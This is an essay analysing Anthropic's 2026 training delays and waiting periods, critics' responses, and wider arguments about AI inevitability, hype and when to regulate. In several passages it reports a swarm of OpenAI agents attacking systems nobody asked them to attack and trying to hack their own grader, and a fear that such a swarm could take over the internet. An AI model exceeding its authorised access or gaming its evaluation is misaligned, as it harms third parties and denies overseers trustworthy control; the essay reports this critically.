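Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the request was a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them for such dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but legislators could have used the time too. Still, Congress has passed no such law in three years, so it probably would not have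 passed one in six months.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. No government adopted the ban, and AI companies continued their work.

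In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and political means to slow down together.

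### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei took up the employees' cause in September and reused their title. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

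He proposed a remedy with three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law on frontier AI and described steps that Anthropic was taking without one. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would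 last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because the filters that detect misuse were not good enough. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

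Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap to investor pressure on AI companies to release models. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market that month.

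These measures used resources that could have gone into a stronger model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from teams that advance the frontier to safety work. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A late release is also expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay shortens the most profitable period.

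### What Amodei now says about inevitability

Amodei had long said that nobody could stop AI. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called the technology's progress "inexorable" and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." By steering, he meant choosing what order to build things in, what to use them for and how to introduce them. This view is deterministic about AI's arrival but holds that people can choose its form and effects.

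In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei described the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI as "fundamentally untenable". He thought its creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or even since people learned to control fire. He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He foresaw at most a slight slowdown, in which democracies could deny chips to their rivals and use some of the resulting lead to proceed more cautiously.

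Eight months later he wrote that companies must slow down. He did not explain in September how this fit with his earlier argument that substantial slowing was untenable. The most likely explanation is that he had come to see the danger as greater, since both of the reasons he gave are about danger and neither makes an agreement with China easier to enforce. But if a greater danger is enough to make slowing possible, then slowing was always possible, and he had earlier judged that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

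His November essay retains part of the old view. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build it first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. These are mostly reasons not to want a pause, and only the first also bears on whether a pause could work. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, so he evidently thinks his own company could stop.

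Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and societies. In his January essay, he called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The same criticism could apply to his claim in that essay that slowing down was untenable, because other companies have one more reason not to try when the head of a leading AI company says it cannot work.

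### How six weeks become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small mainly because research continues during the wait. Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas, so a training run that starts in January should use better methods than one that started in November. The chips they would have used for pretraining can run experiments or further train existing models, and current Claude models continue to write code and help with research. The company therefore loses only the extra help the new model would have given if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

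A calculation much simpler than the project's model shows how small that loss can be. Suppose that the new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one does. A 42-day postponement makes the researchers work at the old speed for 42 more days, which sets them back by

delay = 42 × (1 − 1/*g*) days

If the new model would speed up research by 6%, *g* is 1.06 and the delay is about 2.4 days. If it would speed up research by 50%, the delay is 14 days. If all research stopped for the six weeks, the delay would be 42 days.

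The result therefore depends on how much better the new model is than the old one at research, and on whether the researchers carry on as before. Moving 100 of them to safety work would add to the delay. The formula also assumes that dangerous capabilities come from the gradual accumulation of research. If the next model were itself dangerous, postponing its training by six weeks would postpone the danger by nearly as long. But if OpenAI or another rival reached dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay would not postpone them.

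Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the wait recurs with every generation and each late model also delays the ones it would have helped to build. Lifland gives estimates for the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

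| Waiting period | AI research automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | about 2 months later* | about 3.5 to 5 months later* | 126 days later |

*Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

These figures are medians or single runs from a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland says his are highly uncertain. They also assume that companies start applying the wait soon and do so consistently. Gould and Bostock explain the modest result as they do the six-week case, by saying that researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

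They compare the result with the target Amodei described in September, when he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would gain about a tenth of a year.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He and Lifland can both be right, because a product released six weeks late loses six weeks of sales even if the underlying research has hardly slowed. The delay may therefore have cost Anthropic a lot of money while gaining the world very little time. The world also gets better-protected weights, a benefit the model does not include.

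### The critics' case

Twelve days before Amodei's essay, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) summarises the complaint as being that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments that the company had dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They agreed that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings, but are unlikely to have shared a view of what it should do instead.

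The mathematician Olle Häggström wants AI development to stop. In September he compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control and that nothing happens during each 14-day wait. The waits would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Research does continue during the waits, so the actual gain would be smaller.

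Lifland objects mainly to the plan behind the measures. He calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not lead China by that much, so the two countries would have to slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

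Amodei answers such critics with what he calls the Race to the Top: Anthropic competes at the front of the field, adopts a responsible practice, and tells recruits and customers about it, and other companies copy the practice to avoid losing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this can work, but points out that a company at the front also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. He believes that even the best company's precautions are inadequate, in which case the improved practices are not worth the faster development.

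Others doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell, but the evaluators to whom Anthropic has given employee-like access could try to find out, which is a good reason to have them.

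### Changing what a model can do

Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, without delaying the model, which it released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%.

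The change doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The score still rose by 48 points from one model to the next, but it would have risen by 57.5 without the change, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product.

Anthropic can put a filter between its models and its users, but Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so anyone can run the model without a filter. Any protection has to be in the weights, and someone with enough computing power and the material left out of training could still train the model on it. Leaving that material out does not seem to have hurt the model's standing. On 3 December, Kimi led all open-weight models on one independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*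 (2026). A company under strong competitive pressure could therefore make its product somewhat less dangerous, at least when it gave up little by doing so.

### Delay by one company and by several

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said that the company had released its first model later than it could have, at a commercial cost. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the AI boom and the race between companies began despite Anthropic's restraint. Amodei said that rivals did, however, copy Anthropic's policy for handling more powerful models.

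Whether stopping alone is a good bet depends on how others would respond. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates Anthropic's position by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if somebody else does. Stopping then costs 20 percentage points. Suppose, though, that a dramatic halt by Anthropic has a chance *q* of bringing about a joint slowdown, and that AI would then have a 95% chance of going well. Stopping is the better choice when

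0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80

which requires *q* to be above about 57%. If Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, so that the 80% is really 60%, any chance at all is enough. Häggström and Amodei disagree about both of those numbers, and no past case settles either.

There is more agreement about a joint slowdown. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells them chips, had dissented two days earlier. OpenAI also paused some training during 2026. Reece (2026) writes in *Today's AI safety posts* that on the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. None of these leaders has yet agreed to a joint delay with a date and a way to check it.

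One obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Governments can remove the legal obstacle or order the delay themselves. Parekh reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

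In November Amodei suggested a law under which a federal agency could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which would slow the work that continued during Anthropic's six-week training delay. Either rule would hold back all the American companies, so none would lose ground to another by complying, but neither would bind Moonshot.

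## Whether a claim of inevitability is a reason to act

People who call a technology inevitable usually mean that it will spread, which leaves open what form it takes and whom it harms. Few believe that its arrival, form and effects are all fixed, in which case nobody could gain anything by trying to shape it. If a technology is likely to spread, that is a reason to act early, because its form is easiest to change before many people depend on it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A senator who is sure that everyone will use AI has more reason to write rules for it than one who expects it to fade as NFTs did.

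This holds even for a very strong version of determinism. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, accepts this for the sake of argument but notes that the order and timing would still be open. The delay can be long, as when engineers in London built one of Charles Babbage's calculating engines in 1991, well over a century after he designed it, although workshops of his day could probably have made the parts. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, far fewer people in the Americas might have died of imported diseases.

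People who expect a technology to spread still disagree about what to do. Some want to adapt to it and speed it up, and others want to wait until it has proven useful, steer it early, refuse it, or make society better able to absorb the damage.

### Adapt and speed up

The policy analyst Adam Thierer made the best-known case for speed in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that an invention will cause serious harm, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. His main example was the internet. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and American companies went on to dominate the online economy. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize go further and want to hasten automation as well as permit it.

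There is also a safety argument for speed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) supposes that large organisations, which do most of the defending, have the newest technology, while small groups that might attack have to use older technology. If technology improves at a rate *g* each year and the small groups are *T* years behind, the defenders' advantage is proportional to

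(1 + *g*)ᵀ

With a ten-year lag, doubling the growth rate from 2% to 4% raises this ratio from 1.22 to 1.48, an improvement of about 21%. AI might give small groups some of the newest capabilities straight away. If it closed half of the gap, the improvement would fall to about 9%, and if it closed the whole gap, there would be no improvement. Faster science also makes attacks more powerful in absolute terms, so the better ratio matters little if a single successful attack could kill millions of people.

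Thierer's approach depends on people noticing and correcting harm. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare transport with social media in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Investigators can often trace a crash to a faulty product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, so companies have faced much less pressure to fix it. Allowing new technologies by default is therefore safest when people can identify the cause of any harm.

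### Wait until use is proven

A buyer often loses little by waiting, because the product will still be for sale next year. The South Korean universities that built virtual campuses could have saved most of the money by first checking whether students visited someone else's.

Lee Vinsel wants critics of technology to focus on harm that people are suffering now. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of a 2024 essay of his, describes his complaint that academics denounce harmful technology and then study the latest hyped products, which few people use and which haven't hurt anyone yet. His advice is good for a researcher choosing a topic, but a legislature that always followed it would act only after people had been harmed.

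*Radical Optionality* (Bullock and Winter, 2026) recommends a more active kind of waiting. It advises governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they gather better information and acquire the legal powers to act on what they learn. It rejects the precautionary approach, under which developers would have to prove their systems safe first, partly because that approach starts from uncertainty about the risks and so offers little guidance on what to regulate. The plan would help officials notice a problem sooner, but it would not make the industry easier to regulate by then, because companies would have more money to spend on lobbying and more customers who would object.

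### Steer early

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and funders change the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Allan Dafoe, a co-author, also gave the best account of how competition forces societies to adopt powerful technologies. He evidently thinks this pressure leaves room to influence when technologies arrive.

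Sandberg, another co-author, describes three ways for a technology to reduce risk. It can make a dangerous technology safer, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. It can protect people without changing the danger, as new encryption methods protect secrets from quantum computers, which could break most older methods. The American standards agency published the first such methods in August 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough to do this. Or it can replace the dangerous technology, as solar power can replace coal. Early solar subsidies had a lasting effect because the price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, and ten doublings cut it by almost 90%.

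Safety features tend to work less well when they are added late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks, but many officers resented them. Sandberg cites a report that the military may have set the codes to all zeros.

He prefers speeding up protection to slowing down danger, because slowing requires everyone to agree. Suppose that a project would do more harm than good, and that each of 20 laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

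1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A protective project needs only one funder. If each of 20 potential funders has a 10% chance of seeing its value, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will pay for it.

The approach requires people to know in advance which technologies are dangerous, and they are often wrong. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg admits that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to classify, and AI is one. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the training methods that made language models less harmful were also key to making them commercial products, so work on safety helped the technology spread.

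Protection may also not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because it would have to work against every kind of weapon that AI might help people build, and a vaccine, for example, can't stop a cyberattack. Delaying the dangerous technology as well would help, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) doubts that the necessary coordination would be easy. Still, this is only an objection to relying on steering alone. A government that expects AI to make biological attacks easier still has good reason to pay for better screening of DNA orders.

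### Refuse

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat inevitability as part of the sales pitch. In *The AI Con* (2025), they describe "AI" as a marketing term for many different kinds of automation, and encourage people to turn down systems that do not serve them. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) reports their view that hype mixes fact with fantasy to encourage adoption, and adds that describing programs in human terms helps create the misunderstandings that hype depends on. Some academics have taken the same position. *Research as Resistance* (2025) cites a January 2023 post by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij titled "Stop feeding the hype and start resisting".

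The Tow Center's *Strategies for Constructive Technology Criticism* argues that criticism "that only offers rejection" does little good in practice. People already live with many of these technologies, so they need help choosing how to use them. Critics who understand users' lives can also influence the next design.

People can refuse to use a technology in order to bargain over how it is used. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The resulting contract allows writers to use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require them to, and it must tell them when it gives them AI-generated material. The strike gave writers more control over whether they use AI, though it did not keep AI out of Hollywood. The writers had this power because the studios needed scripts and the union could call all its members out on strike at once. A single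 employee who refuses to use a program has much less bargaining power.

The reason for refusing AI also matters, because only some objections depend on how well it works. Someone who refuses AI because it doesn't work has to reconsider when it does, and recent results in mathematics have made that position much harder to hold. People can still object to how a company obtained its training data, or to a manager's use of AI to watch staff, however good the system becomes.

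### Build resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread slowly, because organisations take years to change how they work. They explicitly reject technological determinism. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that most benefits and harms arise when people put a system to use, so employers, hospitals, courts and regulators all have chances to change the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor also think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI in 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology, but he has conceded that his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong.

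Since governments cannot foresee AI's effects, Narayanan and Kapoor want them to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend some policies however AI develops, including protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts, funding research on risks and setting up early warning systems. They also favour competition and openly released models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

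The opposite policy is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail, because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also leave society exposed if someone stole the one model that everybody relied on.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He agreed that AI had so far affected jobs slowly, but thought its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they are optimistic about safety because defenders can use the same tools as attackers.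 Their optimism was never based on slow adoption, since attackers can use AI without waiting for slow organisations. For example, programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years and have become standard tools for defence.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, and conclude that governments should focus on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids that cannot yet defend themselves. But their estimate also weakens that conclusion, because if a dangerous capability becomes public within months, defenders have only those months to prepare for whatever they did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate, and they warned that neglecting this work would lead to harsher measures later. The next month the government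 took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

Some of their other premises have weakened. They wrote that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, but training a frontier model takes scarce chips and large data centres. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but a year later Dario Amodei attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI's help in building AI. They also expected systems to prove themselves reliable before anyone trusted them with important work, but nobody had given such work to the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked other people's computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That would not be evidence against the essay, and most of the policies it recommends would be worth having even if AI turned out to be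 highly abnormal.

### When a warning helps the seller

Vinsel introduced the term criti-hype in 2021. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". Suppose a company claims that its software can read people's emotions from their faces, and a critic warns that governments will use the software to pick out dissidents. The critic opposes the company but has accepted its main claim, and a police chief or personnel manager who hears the warning may conclude that the software works.

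*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of emotion recognition software. In 2021 the US senator Jeff Merkley worried that it would let governments identify dissidents in public places with great accuracy. That worry might lead to a ban on using it at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. Faces are an unreliable guide to feelings, so some applicants would lose jobs because of the software's mistakes. Campaigners in Europe moved the debate from mass manipulation to these ordinary failures, and the EU's AI Act now bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety.

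But a warning may be true. In his 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Einstein assumed that a uranium bomb might work, and it did. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) appeals to the basic risk-management rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A critic who refuses to discuss any power that a promoter has claimed will miss the cases where the promoter is right. The philosopher Seth Lazar also defends looking ahead, though in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* he limits himself to possibilities that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI.

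A reader can check a warning by tracing its evidence. If the evidence comes only from the company's own demonstrations, the warning is no better supported than the company's advertising. If outsiders have tested the system, or the company has admitted something that hurts its sales, the warning deserves more weight. A reader can also ask whether the harm depends on the product working. An emotion detector can make someone lose a job even if it works badly, but an AI would probably have to write working code to take over the internet.

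Some critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about current problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown.

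The experiments measured what individuals worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that they do not show how warnings affect research funding and what regulators work on, where money and staff are limited. The experiments also did not test Vinsel's idea, since a reader could stay worried about discrimination and still come to overestimate what AI can do.

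### What early action is worth

A simple model helps to show when a forecast should change a decision. Suppose that acting early costs *c* and would avert all the harm a technology might do. If nobody acts early, the technology spreads with probability *p* and causes a loss *L*, but late action could still avert a share *s* of that loss. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, and it is better to act early when

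*p*(1 − *s*)*L* > *c*

Let early action cost 1 and the possible loss be 20. The table gives the probability of spread above which early action is worthwhile.

| Share of the loss that late action could avert (*s*) | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 |

If late action could undo half the damage from a technology, early action is justified when the chance of the technology spreading is above one in ten. If late action could undo 95% of the damage, early action only breaks even when the technology is certain to spread. Even proof of inevitability would then give an official no reason to hurry, while a technology that might never spread could deserve attention now if its effects were hard to reverse.

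Probability and irreversibility count equally in the formula, but irreversibility usually matters more in practice because it varies more. Raising the probability that a technology will spread from 50% to 100% doubles the value of early action, while lowering the share of the loss that late action could avert from 95% to 50% raises it tenfold. A promoter's claim of inevitability concerns only *p*. For a technology in Gartner's trough, a 40% chance of recovery is a more sensible starting point than certainty.

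People can also change *s*. An AI developer lowers it by publishing a model's weights. A city that signs a one-year contract for a chatbot can undo the decision more cheaply than one that dismisses the staff who answered its phones.

The model leaves out a good deal. Early action rarely prevents the whole loss, because people who act before they understand a technology make mistakes. If early action prevents only 70% of the loss and late action prevents 50%, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Late action also has its own costs, which strengthens the case for acting early, but early action may delay benefits, which is a reason to wait. Acting can also change *p*, since a rule may slow the technology's spread and public panic about being left behind may speed it up.

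Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations like this for AI catastrophes. There is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the odds, so forecasters' figures can differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but a decision may depend only on whether the probability is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and the estimates run from 0.2 to 0.9, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they run from 0.001 to 0.5, the calculation can't determine whether to act, and policies that would help whether the probability is above or below the threshold look more attractive.

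The biggest omission is learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology by expanding it and by waiting. Expansion can reveal benefits or dangers, but the company cannot reverse it. Waiting delays the benefits but keeps open the choice to stop. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

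They prove that a regulator who wants the best worst-case result can set a speed limit on how far the technology may expand in each period, and adjust it as evidence comes in. The limit stops a company from going too fast. If the company chooses to go slower, society gains too, because a risk that deters the company should deter society even more. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy halfway.

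The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, and it does not show where to set the cap for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 letter calling for a pause premature in hindsight, because people had learned a great deal from larger models without significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, three months before Amodei described the attack by OpenAI's agents.

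### Questions for an official

An official who hears that a technology is inevitable could ask:

1. Who gains if I believe this, and who pays if it turns out to be wrong?
2. Is the claim that someone can build the technology, that people will use it, that it must take this form, or that its effects are fixed?
3. What date and what number does the forecast give?
4. What result would the forecaster accept as a failure?
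5. What evidence is there from people who are not selling it?
6. Do users keep coming back once the free trial or subsidy ends?
7. What could we still change in five years, and at what cost?

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) offers a demanding standard for the fifth question. It treats a claim about what an AI system can do as hype unless the claim rests on rigorous theory or on well-designed research whose results can be reproduced and hold outside the original experiment. A school that wants to buy an AI tutor could ask whether the trial involved pupils the same age as its own and used the tutor as its teachers would.

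Gartner's 2022 metaverse forecast did well on the third question, so we can now say that it failed. Barnett and colleagues give no date for full automation, so an official cannot plan a budget around their claim even if it is true. A city considering a virtual town hall in 2022 would have struggled with the sixth question, because so few people returned to virtual worlds for anything but play. A city considering an AI assistant today would find plenty of regular users, and should spend most of its time on the seventh question. It could, for instance, insist on keeping its own copy of its records and being able to change supplier.

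### Teaching people to recognise hype

In *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025) say they want the public to learn to ask such questions. They see hype as a deliberate effort to direct people's hopes towards futures that often benefit elites, so they think it concerns citizens as well as investors. In April 2026 they and two colleagues from German media organisations released Human-IST's *Hype Literacy Toolkit* (2026), a free online course for journalists, students and academics. It is designed to help people recognise hype, understand the tactics behind it and talk more carefully about technologies such as AI.

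No published study seems to have tested whether the course works. The nearest evidence comes from lessons in spotting false news. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues found that a short list of tips made Americans about 27% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, though the tips had no clear effect in a survey in rural India. Spotting false headlines is also easier to teach than judging forecasts, because the teacher already knows the right answers and doesn't have to wait until 2035 to check them.

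Lack of knowledge may also be only part of the problem. In *Why Tech Hype Seduces Us Again and Again*, Haiven (2026) lists common explanations for why people fall for hype, including the fear of being left behind and the hope of making money from it. Someone who bought an NFT to resell it at a higher price did not need to believe the promises if they expected a later buyer to believe them.

A fair test would be to give the course to a randomly chosen half of a group, ask everyone to put probabilities on forecasts with dates, and compare the two halves' accuracy a few years later. The forecasts would have to include some that came true, because a course that taught people in 2022 to dismiss every promoter would have steered them away from the metaverse but also left them unprepared for ChatGPT.
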